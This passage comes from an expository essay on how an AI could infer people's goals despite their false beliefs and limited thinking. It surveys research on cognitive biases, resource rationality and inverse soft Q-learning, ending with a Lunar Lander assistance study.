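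Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of assumed options, since a set that includes all of the person's real options rules out B3. This usually protects the robot because the set then contains something she rejected that really was worse. The peanut shopper is an exception. She noticed only one packet, so she rejected nothing. The large set causes the error here because it includes packets she didn't notice, all of them better than the one she chose. It seems that a robot should include many options a person might have considered but remain unsure whether she considered each of them.

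A person may also consider fewer options because of how they understand the task. In a further experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal", while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The simulated person had to cross lava to reach the goal, although a path that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot's regret was 0.67, about three times the B2 average.

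### How much thinking she can afford

The update also takes for granted that the person can carry it out. Resource rationality replaces the question of which action is best with the question of which way of deciding is best. As Griffiths puts the objective, the person uses the procedure d that maximises

E[ U(d) ] − cost(d)

where E[ U(d) ] is the expected utility of the action that the procedure leads to, and cost(d) is what the time and effort of following it are worth to her. The maximum is over the procedures she is capable of using, not over everything a computer could do.

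Suppose the driver could save 4 minutes by taking a route through back streets, but would need 5 minutes with a map to work it out. Taking the usual road without thinking is worth −20, while studying the map and then driving is worth −16 − 5 = −21, so she is right not to look for the shortcut. An AI that finds the shortcut in a millisecond, and assumes that she found it too, will infer that she likes the main road enough to give up 4 minutes for it. Under the same objective, she should study the map if she is going to drive home this way all year, because by the second day the shortcut will have saved more than the 5 minutes she spent finding it.

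Griffiths describes the same mistake on a larger scale. A superintelligent AI that watched people fail to find a cure for cancer should infer that the problem is too hard for them, not that they have no interest in a cure. To do so, it has to simulate an agent with much less computing power than its own. But the objective depends on the list of procedures and the resources each one uses. A modeller who can choose both freely can make almost any behaviour appear rational, so the resource estimates need some separate evidence.

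Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use behaviour to estimate how much a person thinks, without assuming that the person has chosen the best amount. They begin with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find in a maze, but goes to the blue star when the way to the orange one is hard to work out, even though the path to the orange star is just as long. Noisy rationality can't explain the switch, because in that model the chance of an action depends only on its true value, not on how hard that value is to compute. A limit on search does explain it, and implies that a hint about the first turn may be all the help the agent needs.

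Their method requires a procedure that can stop at any step and still give a usable answer, such as a search that goes one move deeper each time. If b is the number of steps a person takes before acting, the model's probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ over b of p(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

where R is the reward function and p(b) is the chance that this person stops after b steps. The computer fits R and p(b) together, looking for the pair that best accounts for her actions. This sounds expensive, since it has to try every budget, but a search of 20 steps passes through the results for 1 to 19 on the way, so trying all 20 takes no longer than trying the last.

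In simulated mazes, the method almost perfectly recovered the budgets of five agents that searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a noise model. These results are close to a best case, because the agents chose their moves in the way the method assumes.

The gains on human data were much smaller. Jacob and colleagues used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. The budget is the number of steps the speaker takes in reasoning about the other player. Someone who calls a purple patch "blue" because another patch is more purple has taken at least one step. With a separate budget for each level of skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the noise model. With a separate budget for each level of difficulty, it did slightly worse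 than the noise model, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, where the budget is the number of positions searched, the budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves. An earlier method, which varies how much players rely on search instead of habit, predicted between 43.6% and 43.8%.

The estimated budgets are more interesting than the accuracy. They rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, even though Jacob and colleagues fitted each group separately. In the colour game, the weakest pairs appeared not to reason about the other player at all, while the stronger ones sometimes did. This is decent evidence that the budget measures something like thinking, but not that the method improves reward inference, since every chess player in the data wants to win. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is good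 at predicting what it can observe but offers less assurance about the hidden quantities in a model. Here, two models with nearly equal accuracy attribute people's errors to different causes, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which model is right.

### One equation, two readings

Changing a term in the update does not determine whether the result is a belief-and-constraint model or a bias model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues represent an optimist by replacing the real dynamics with

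P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · exp( ω · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ] )

so that, for positive ω, outcomes she values more seem more likely. A modeller who watched her pursue a single goal could copy the resulting probabilities into P, call them her mistaken belief, and predict exactly the same behaviour.

The two readings predict different behaviour when her goal changes. A belief about the world should not depend on what she wants, but the optimism formula contains r and V, so its probabilities change with her goals. Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and she is planning a picnic. If a dry day is worth one point more to her than a wet one and ω is 1, the formula makes her 73% sure that it will stay dry. Someone who believes that local forecasts exaggerate rain, and who treats 50% as 27%, is just as confident, so neither of them brings a tent. The next Saturday has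 the same forecast, but both have planted seedlings, and a wet day is now worth one point more to each of them than a dry one. The optimist is 73% sure that it will rain, so she doesn't water her garden. The one who distrusts the forecast still expects a dry day, so she waters hers.

To run this as a test, an AI would fit both models to the person's behaviour under one goal, then use them, without refitting, to predict her behaviour under another. A change in behaviour alone wouldn't show which model is better. In a small icy maze with two rewards, Chan and colleagues' simulated optimist risks falling into a hole to reach the larger reward, and changes direction when the researchers swap the rewards. A person who wrongly thought that the ice wasn't slippery might do the same. The AI would need to check whether a single set of beliefs about the ice explains the paths taken both before and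 after the swap.

Some formulas named after biases pass the test. The formula for the illusion of control raises each real probability to a power and rescales the results. Because it uses only the real probabilities, it gives the same distorted dynamics for every goal, so it can equally be described as a mistaken belief that the world is more predictable than it is. Prospect theory's weighting fails because an outcome's weight depends on where the person ranks it. With the weights from the earlier gamble, a 20% chance of the middle prize counts as 11%, but it would count as 26% if her tastes changed so that she wanted that prize most.

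The test requires that the same uncertain event matters under both goals and that the AI knows the goal has changed. The second condition is hard to meet when the AI is trying to infer the goal, so the test works best when an experimenter sets the goals or the person states them. People who want different things may also gather different information. Someone hoping for a dry day may look for blue sky and someone hoping for rain may watch the clouds, so their sincere beliefs can differ in the way the optimism formula predicts. Checking what each person has seen would help rule this out.

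A person who fails the test can still be rational in some sense. Griffiths considers someone making decisions about a twenty-year career who can plan only five years ahead. If she judges the odds accurately, she will pass up unlikely opportunities whose main benefit would come after those five years. If she overestimates her chances, she will try for them and often fail, but trying may put her in a position to benefit later. Her probabilities then shift towards whatever she wants, as in the optimism formula, but given her limited planning, this can be better for her than being accurate.

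## How many known biases can mistaken beliefs or limited thinking explain?

A model of the career planner doesn't need a separate formula for her overconfidence, because it follows from how far ahead she can plan. Psychologists and economists have tried to derive many textbook biases in a similar way. Finding a belief that would produce a given error is easy, but it is harder to show that people hold that belief or that it predicts anything besides the error.

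### The gambler's fallacy

After three heads in a row, many people expect tails. Rabin (2000), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, derives this from one false belief. The person thinks that each outcome comes from an urn of N balls, and that nobody puts the balls back. If the long-run rate of heads is θ, the urn starts with θN heads, so after one head the chance of another is

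(θN − 1) / (N − 1)

If the urn holds ten balls, five of them heads, she puts the chance of a second head after a first at 4/9, or about 44%. With four balls, it is 1/3. The chance approaches the true 50% as the number of balls, N, grows, so a smaller N means a stronger fallacy. She otherwise reasons by Bayes' rule. To keep the mathematics manageable, Rabin assumes she thinks the urn is refilled after every two draws.

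The same belief makes the person read too much into streaks when she doesn't know the rate. Suppose a financial analyst is equally likely to be bad, average or good, and the person's urn holds four balls, one for each of four years.

| Analyst | Share of successful years | Real chance of two successes running | Chance she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 × 0/3 = 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 4/16 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/12 |
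| Good | 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 6/12 |

After an analyst succeeds twice, Bayes' rule gives a 64% probability that the analyst is good if it uses the real chances of success, and 75% if it uses the chances she believes in. Streaks surprise her from any analyst, but most from those who seldom succeed, so she takes a streak as a stronger sign of talent than it is. If every analyst is in fact average, a quarter of them will succeed twice in a row, when she expects only a sixth to. She will conclude that some analysts are gifted, and she may pay for their advice.

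This model has an advantage over a list of biases because it uses one belief to explain both expecting a streak to end and treating it as proof of skill, which look like opposite errors.

The gambler's fallacy, the false belief that a random outcome is less likely after it has just occurred, fits some of the evidence Rabin reviews well. In an experiment by Gold and Hester, students heard that a coin had just landed red four times in a row. They then chose between 70 points for sure and a gamble that paid 100 if the next flip showed a particular colour. Of the 29 students who needed red, 24 took the sure points, compared with 8 of the 30 who needed black. New Jersey's lottery shows that the fallacy also affects real bets. Winners share a pool, so an unpopular number pays more. Numbers that won again within a week paid $349 on average, compared with $260 for numbers that hadn't won for eight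 weeks, though there were only eight numbers in the first group.

However, the urn doesn't seem to match the students' belief exactly. When Gold and Hester put a 24-minute break before the crucial flip, the fallacy shrank, with 18 of 32 students taking the sure points when they needed red and 13 of 29 when they needed black. They hadn't forgotten the streak, because they reviewed the earlier flips just before continuing. A break doesn't change the balls in an urn, but the students acted more as if it weakened a coin's tendency to end a streak.

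Large samples are harder for the urn model to explain. Rabin cites a study in which people thought there was more than a one in ten chance that over 750 of 1,000 babies born on one day would be boys. The real chance is almost zero. Someone who thought births were drawn from an urn without replacement would expect large samples to be even more balanced than they are, so the model predicts an error in the opposite direction.

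Rabin points out that she would eventually learn that the flips are independent if she gave that possibility any weight at all. His long-run results therefore need her to have ruled out the truth from the start. With a four-ball urn, she ends up certain that a good analyst is average, because she thinks a good analyst can't fail two years in a row, and eventually this one does. In *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, Noor and Payró (2026) propose a different belief, that a coin's bias shifts to correct past imbalances. A person who believes this also underestimates how likely streaks are, but she never rules out the true rate.

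Such a belief could come from experience. Miller and Sanjurjo (2015), in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies*, prove that a standard way of measuring what follows a streak is biased in short sequences. If you toss a fair coin three times, you can record what share of the heads on the first two tosses are followed by another head. Six of the eight possible sequences have at least one head on those tosses, and the average share over those six is 5/12, or 42%. The average is below 50% because it counts each sequence once, although heads that follow heads are bunched together in a few sequences. A person who kept score this way would wrongly conclude that heads tend to be followed by tails, though it is a guess that anyone does.

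The philosopher Kevin Dorst explains the gambler's fallacy without assuming a firm false belief. In his essay *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, a woman wonders which of two cars will get the front parking spot. The process may be steady, tend to switch after a streak, or tend to stick. If she thinks switching is somewhat more likely than sticking, her average prediction after a streak will lean towards a switch, even if she considers a steady process the most likely of the three. Her prediction is reasonable for parking spots, but this explanation works less well for a coin she knows is fair.

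### Expecting patterns and change

People sometimes make the opposite error to the gambler's fallacy and expect a streak to continue. In an experiment by Edwards that Rabin describes, 120 air force trainees predicted 1,000 signals one at a time. Edwards reported the gambler's fallacy in the first 200 predictions and the opposite error in the last 600.

A belief that the world changes would produce this reverse pattern. In many laboratory tasks, people respond faster and more accurately to a stimulus that continues a recent run of repetitions or alternations, even when the order is random. Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, explain this with an observer who believes that the rate of repetition may change at any moment. She assumes that on each trial the rate stays the same with probability α and otherwise takes a new value. After each stimulus she updates by Bayes' rule, then mixes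 the result with her original prior in the proportions α and 1 − α to allow for a change. This repeated mixing makes the influence of each observation fade roughly exponentially. If α were 1, she would gather ever more evidence about a fixed rate and the effect would die out with practice, but in people it persists.

After four heads, a person expects tails if she believes the flips are like draws from an urn, and heads if she believes the world is changing. She could hold the first belief about coins and the second about lights on a screen. But to predict her, an AI has to know beforehand which belief she will apply, and neither derivation provides that.

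A belief in patterns may also explain probability matching. Suppose a green light comes on 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, in random order. Someone who always predicts green will be right 70% of the time, but people tend to predict green on only about 70% of trials. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* calculates that this makes them right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If a person thinks the order follows a rule, predicting green every time means giving up on finding it, so she tries out rules instead. Any rule that fits what she has seen will have her predict green about 70% of the time, but because the order is random, her predictions match the lights only by chance.

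Green and colleagues (2010), in *Alterations in choice behavior by manipulations of world model*, tested this kind of explanation by changing what people believed. They gave participants cues suggesting different processes behind the outcomes, while keeping the actual statistics the same. Participants' choices changed strongly in the direction expected under the suggested process. This is much better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and observed the predicted effect.

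A habit of looking for patterns could well be useful elsewhere. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, simulated the evolution of artificial animals that had to predict repeating strings. Animals with enough neural capacity to learn the strings went on to match probabilities when the sequence had no pattern, and did worse there than simpler animals that kept choosing the more common option. Matching could therefore be a by-product of a useful ability, though the simulation can't show that humans acquired it this way.

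Limited mental resources, rather than a mistaken belief, could also explain why old observations lose influence. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* describes people who don't think the world is changing but who need mental effort to maintain precise beliefs. Their best policy is then to let old observations fade exponentially, much as in Yu and Cohen's model. In a prediction task with fixed probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, people's predictions kept fluctuating and leaned towards recent stimuli. They also leaned slightly away from stimuli further back. The paper considers two kinds of penalty on mental effort, and only a penalty on precision reproduced this lean away from older stimuli.

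People need different kinds of help depending on which explanation is right. If a person wrongly thinks the probabilities are changing, convincing her that they aren't should help. If keeping precise beliefs takes her too much mental effort, she needs a written tally.

### Impatience

Hyperbolic discounting has an unusually neat derivation, which Sozou published in 1998. Suppose a person is perfectly patient but thinks that a promised reward may disappear before it arrives. If it disappears at a constant rate λ, its chance of surviving for a time D is exp(−λD), which is ordinary exponential discounting. But she doesn't know λ. If her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of survival is an average over all the possible rates:

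∫ (1/k) · exp(−λ/k) · exp(−λD) dλ = 1 / (1 + kD)

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The discounted value falls steeply at first because the reward may be very risky, then flattens because a reward that has survived a long time was probably safe all along.

With k = 1 per day, it gives the same answers as before when she chooses today between 10 on some date and 15 two days later. She takes the 10 if the first date is today, but plans to wait for the 15 if the first date is ten days away.

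If both rewards are still on offer after the ten days, she has evidence that λ is low. By Bayes' rule, her beliefs about λ still follow an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt), which after ten days is 1/11. The 15 therefore has a chance of 1/(1 + 2/11) = 85% of surviving two more days, and is worth 12.7 to her. She waits, as she planned to. An unknown risk explains why her answers to two questions on the same day conflict, but not why Alice, who set out for the café, went into the doughnut shop. For the model to produce that change of mind, she would also have to ignore the evidence from the reward's survival.

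This explanation also requires rather extreme beliefs. Someone who is indifferent between 10 now and 15 in two days would have to think that a third of such promises fail within two days. That may be sensible if she has dealt with unreliable people, but it is a strange belief about a university's payments office. And since people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, she would also have to think that large payments are safer.

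A limit on foresight does better on the change of mind. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), Gabaix and Laibson assume a patient person who values future events by imagining them, with an error that grows with distance. If the variance of her error is ν²D, the variance of the values she expects to meet is σ², and a typical event is worth nothing, then the best estimate multiplies what she imagines by

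σ² / (σ² + ν²D) = 1 / (1 + kD), with k = ν²/σ²

The formula is the same, but k now measures how blurred her view of the future is. Because the view sharpens as the date approaches, she does switch to the 10 on the day. This explanation doesn't account for Beth, who went the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop. A person with blurred foresight has no reason to restrict her later choices, since she should expect her later self to see the options more clearly. Beth's detour makes sense only if she expects to choose worse when she is close to the doughnuts.

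People who avoid the effort of thinking can also look impatient in how they save. *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers* (Ilut and Valchev, 2022) models people who know their income and wealth but need effort to work out how much to spend. They think hard only in unfamiliar situations. Someone who habitually spends too much has almost no savings, so her situation stays familiar and she never reconsiders. An observer would assume she cares little about the future. But if a change of policy put her in unfamiliar circumstances, she might think again and largely drop the habit, which a model with a fixed discount rate wouldn't predict.

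### Risk and loss

People may avoid gambles because they perceive numbers imprecisely. Khaw, Li and Woodford develop this idea in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021). Their person registers the logarithm of an amount X with some random error, in the way that people judge brightness or weight. Knowing that her impression is unreliable, she combines it with her expectation of what amounts are usual. Her typical estimate then grows in proportion to X^β instead of X, where

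β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here σ² is the variance of the log amounts she expects to meet and ν² is the variance of her error. Because β is below 1, she underestimates how much larger a large amount is. Offered a chance p of X or a sure amount C, she will usually take the gamble only if

X > C · (1/p)^(1/β)

If β is 0.8, she prefers a 50% chance of winning a prize to a sure $10 only if the prize is at least $23.80, while a person with exact perception would accept any prize above $20. The same compression makes her gamble when facing losses, so she would rather take a 50% chance of losing $23 than lose $10 for certain. A single source of error explains both how erratic and how cautious her choices are, which a prospect-theory model has to fit separately.

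Imprecise perception of amounts doesn't explain why people buy lottery tickets. With the same β, a 5% chance would have to pay $423 to beat a sure $10, but Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. To explain that, the model must also assume that people perceive probabilities imprecisely and so shift small ones up towards the middle.

If imprecise perception is the cause, the same errors should appear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* by asking participants to value sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, participants would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, here $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

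In both the lotteries and the mirrors, the 184 people in the main experiment overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones, with the reverse for losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. A mirror with 50 boxes of −$10 and 50 boxes of $14 pays a certain $2, so anyone who turns it down out of apparent loss aversion gives up $2. People who showed the overall pattern more strongly in the lotteries also tended to show it more strongly in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern reflected a taste about risk, people should show it in the lotteries alone, but only 14% did. Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory describes is error caused by the difficulty of valuing complicated things, and that policymakers shouldn't treat it as what people want.

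In a comment on the paper, Banki and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made errors on the questions that checked their understanding of the instructions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly, and valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. The revised version, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argues that noisy answers are enough to create the fourfold pattern. Suppose people are neutral towards risk, but a quarter of their answers are random picks from a list running from $0 to $25, averaging $12.50, while the rest equal the lottery's expected value. The average value for a 10% chance of $25 then rises from $2.50 to $5, and for a 90% chance it falls from $22.50 to $20, so unlikely gains look overvalued and likely ones undervalued.

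Data Colada, a blog on research methods, presented Oprea's paper as a claim that prospect theory's explanation is wrong. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]* says this isn't quite right because prospect theory describes what people choose, and economists have long been ambivalent about why they choose it. In his longer response to the comment, Oprea says that some of the criticism refutes claims he never made, and that it does not challenge his argument that complexity influences how people value lotteries.

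The comment seems to me to weaken the strongest reading of the experiment, because people who understood that a mirror was certain mostly stopped making the error with mirrors but kept making it with lotteries. This doesn't prove that taste explains the lottery valuations. Oprea cites evidence that risk itself makes a problem harder to think about, so a person might value mirrors correctly and still misjudge lotteries. He also found that changing how people were asked for valuations altered their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did, whereas a stable taste for safety shouldn't depend on how the question is asked.

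### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. Lieder and colleagues, in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), treat it as the result of a sensible decision to stop thinking. A person adjusts her estimate step by step, and each step takes time but improves the estimate less than earlier steps did.

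In a simplified version, she starts 80 points from the best answer, and each step halves the distance. Each point of error costs her 1 cent, and each step takes 4 cents' worth of time. The first four steps remove 40, 20, 10 and 5 points, so each saves more than it costs. The fifth would remove only 2.5, so she stops 5 points short, on the side of the anchor. If each step took 8 cents' worth of time, she would stop 10 points short. If steps still cost 4 cents but each point of error cost 2 cents, she would take the fifth step and stop 2.5 points short.

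In a companion paper, *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder and colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they had produced the starting number themselves or the experimenters had provided it. This is good evidence for a limit on thinking, since neither a fixed bias nor a false belief about the quantity predicts that pattern. The theory explains why a person stops adjusting early, given where she began, but not why she would start from a number she knows is irrelevant.

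### The charge of fitting after the fact

Jones and Love (2011) and Bowers and Davis (2012) objected to rational models of this kind in psychology generally. Bowers and Davis called them "just-so stories". A modeller can make almost any behaviour optimal by choosing the person's prior beliefs, goals and costs after seeing the behaviour. The critics also complained that theorists seldom compared their models with simpler mechanisms that don't assume rationality. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues are sympathetic to the approach, but in *The roots of rationality* they describe a lingering concern that without clear constraints everything could count as optimal in some form. They add that a person who chooses how much to think must also think about how much to think about that, and so on without end, so limited thinking can be only approximately optimal.

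Mistaken beliefs have been used to explain even compulsive behavior, such as constant hand-washing. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* describes simulated agents that have false beliefs about how the world works and follow the best policy under those beliefs. The policy looks compulsive to an observer who doesn't share them, though the paper notes that constant hand-washing is reasonable in a pandemic. Such a model shows that false beliefs could produce compulsions, but finding out whether they do requires learning what patients believe.

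Chater and colleagues replied to Jones and Love in 2011 that hardly anyone held the extreme view the pair had attacked. Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that Bayesian modelling is a framework for stating theories. They said that experiments can refute the particular theories stated in it, and that using it doesn't commit anyone to the claim that people are optimal.

That argument defends psychologists better than it would defend an AI. A psychologist can drop a refuted model and build another in the same framework, but an AI that keeps revising a person's supposed beliefs until her behaviour makes sense will always succeed, and can end up attributing to her beliefs she has never held. Research on sequence effects contains a mild example of this kind of revision. Wilder, Jones and Mozer describe Yu and Cohen's observer as tracking how often stimuli repeat. When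 results suggested that people also respond to how often each stimulus appears, Wilder, Jones and Mozer added that to the model. The addition was reasonable, and they supported it with further predictions, but without those it would have been hard to distinguish from a change made only to fit the results.

The objection doesn't apply to the experiments on matching and anchoring. For matching, Green and colleagues changed what people believed about the task, and for anchoring, Lieder and colleagues changed the costs. Behaviour changed as predicted in both cases. A comparable test for discounting would change how far people trust the person making the promise and check whether the discount rate k changes too.

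Even a model that passes such a test can leave the person's preferences unclear. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. She then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and starts to lean towards the Xi'an noodles. This seems irrational, because an option she would never choose has changed her choice.

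Howes and colleagues (2016) explain such reversals by supposing that the diner has fixed preferences but knows them only imprecisely, so she sensibly uses the menu to learn what she likes. Similar dishes are easy to compare. Suppose she thinks that any dish is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her. Before she compares them, each has an expected value of 1/2. Once she notices that one noodle dish is better than another, its expected value rises to 2/3, while that of the eggplant, which is hard to compare with noodles, stays at 1/2.

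Aronowitz then uses an idea from the philosopher Thomas Icard to build a second model with the same mathematics, in which the diner has no fixed ranking behind the blur. Her preferences are just her tendencies to favour one dish or another, and these change with the menu. Both models predict the same orders in every restaurant, and Aronowitz argues that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival like this. An AI that books her table needs to know whether she has a true favourite, but it can't learn this from her choices.

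### Choosing the worse option

Some choices are hard to explain as rational under any assumption. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine facing two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of those asked, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss.

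The popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two totals to another group, everybody chose the better one.

A mistaken belief can't easily explain this, because the question states every amount and every probability. Limited thinking explains only why people failed to notice the better pair. They took the decisions one at a time and didn't add them together, which may not have been worth the effort since the money was imaginary. Limited thinking doesn't explain why they were so strongly drawn to the sure gain in one decision and the gamble in the other. Explaining that requires imprecise numbers or prospect theory.

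If a person prefers more money to less, no reward function defined on her final winnings can make the popular pair the better one, so an AI that takes the choice at face value can't explain it that way. The AI could instead assume that her reward function values a sure gain for its own sake and penalizes a sure loss, which would fit the first group's answers. It would then have to explain why the second group, looking at the same totals, wanted the extra $10.

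## How can an AI work out what a person wrongly believes?

Sometimes an AI can ask people what they believe. A driver can easily say whether she has heard about an accident. But many of the beliefs behind people's actions are hard to put into words, such as how quickly a bicycle will stop or how far a boat will drift after its engine cuts out. The AI has to infer those beliefs from what people do.

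A computer can learn how a boat behaves by recording what happens after each command. It can't learn how a person thinks the boat behaves in the same way, because it can record the state she was in and the command she gave, but the outcome she expected may never have happened.

### Working backwards from a known goal

Suppose someone steering a small craft thinks that one unit of thrust moves it one metre, when each unit moves it two. She wants to travel four metres, so she commands four units and ends up eight metres away. An AI that assumes she understands the craft will infer that she wanted to go eight metres. If the AI already knows that she wanted to go four, it can infer from the same command that she thinks each unit moves the craft one metre.

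Ordinary reward inference takes the dynamics as known and solves for the reward function. In a method called inverse soft Q-learning, Reddy and colleagues do the opposite. They give people tasks with known reward functions and solve for the dynamics that people have in mind. The noisy choice rule, with β set to 1, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action. The values come from a "soft" version of the Bellman update:

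Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ exp( Q(s, a) )

The first sum runs over possible next states and the second over actions. T is the dynamics as the person believes them to be, and R is the known reward function. The ordinary update sets V to the value of the best action. The soft update gives nearly the same value when one action is much better than the others, and a somewhat higher value when several are about equally good.

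The computer has to find both Q and T. Q should make the actions that the person took probable, and Q and T together should satisfy the soft Bellman equation for every state and action. Without the equation, the computer could pick any Q that matched the commands and would learn nothing about her beliefs. Enforcing it exactly throughout the search is difficult, so Reddy and colleagues use the penalty method, which lets the computer break the equation at a price:

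cost = −Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ(s, a)²

Here δ is the gap between the two sides of the equation, and ρ sets how large the penalty for that gap is. The computer adjusts Q and T together to lower the total, so it doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem again for every belief it considers. When there are infinitely many states, it checks the equation only at a random sample of them.

Several beliefs can fit the same actions. If the target is always four metres away and she always commands four units, she may think that each unit moves the craft one metre. A belief that four units will take her to the target wherever it is would fit the data equally well. One of Reddy and colleagues' two remedies is to use several tasks, each with its own reward function and Q but all sharing a single T. If the next target is six metres away and she commands six units, the belief that four units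 will always reach the target no longer fits.

The other remedy is a prior that keeps her supposed beliefs close to the real dynamics. It assumes that whatever she expects from an action is something that some available action could really do:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a*) · f(a* | s, a)

The sum runs over the actions a* she might have meant, and f is the probability that she meant a* when she chose a. She may think the left button does what the down button does, but not that it sends her across the map.

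Reddy and colleagues simulated users who moved around a grid of 49 squares but had mixed up the four direction buttons. The computer's estimates of these users' beliefs became more accurate as it was given data on them heading for more targets. The prior helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but had uneven effects when the mix-up varied across the grid. Another simulated user believed that a sliding object had no inertia, and so kept overshooting when steering it. The method correctly inferred this belief, but it used 1,000 demonstrations of each of 49 tasks, far more than most people would provide.

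Once the AI has learned someone's internal model, it can use that model in tasks where it doesn't know the person's goal. In the grid, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method failed to learn what users who had mixed up the buttons wanted, because it assumed they knew what the buttons did. The same method learned accurate reward functions when the researchers gave it the estimated beliefs. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, because the same action can result from either a different belief or a different goal.

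### Doing what she meant

An assistant can also use the learned beliefs to correct a person's commands as she gives them. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. The assistant uses her internal model to predict where she expects her command to take her, then looks for the command that will really take her there. If outcomes are uncertain, it picks the action whose real distribution of next states is closest to the one she expects.

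When the person steering the craft commands four units, she expects it to move four metres. The real craft needs only two units to go that far, so the assistant issues two. It doesn't have to know why she wants to go four metres or where she will go afterwards, but it does have to be right about what she believes. If she knows how the craft works and wants to go eight metres, the assistant will leave her four metres short. Whether it should override her at all is a separate question.

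Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it, in an order that varied between people.

To find the players' internal model, the researchers drew 100 random versions of the game's physics, varying engine power, game speed and five other settings. They then estimated which versions would make the unassisted play look most sensible. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, and the players' actions made the most sense in a slower game than the real one. Slowing this game also weakens its forces, which fits the researchers' observation that people played as though they underestimated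 gravity and often hit the ground.

Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the assistant. An analysis of variance, which compares the variation due to the assistance with the unexplained variation, gave F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p below 0.0001 for both. The players also rated how much they agreed with a list of statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

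| Statement | Mean rating without assistant | Mean rating with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The differences were statistically significant for four of the five statements, all except "my actions were carried out". Without the assistant, the game carried out every command exactly as given, yet players mostly felt that it didn't do what they intended. They felt this much less when the assistant was changing their commands. Assisted players probably still crashed fairly often, since their mean rating for "I didn't crash" was 3 out of 7.

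### A false belief or slow reactions?

Reddy and colleagues say these results give them confidence that the internal model they recovered is accurate. The results show that the model is useful, but they are weaker evidence that players believed the game was slower than it was, because slow reactions could produce the same estimate.

Suppose a lander is falling at 10 metres per second and its engine can slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second. It needs 20 metres to stop. A player who knows this but takes half a second to respond will fire its engine at about 15 metres and crash. If an AI's model of her leaves out reaction time, the AI will infer that she believes the engine can slow the lander by 3.3 metres per second every second, because 15 metres would then be the right height to fire.

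The assistance would help the player whether she reacts slowly or misunderstands the game's physics. It cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which gives a player with slow reactions more time and also makes the game behave more like the one a mistaken player expects. The higher rating for understanding the physics doesn't show which explanation is true either, since a slower game is probably easier to understand.

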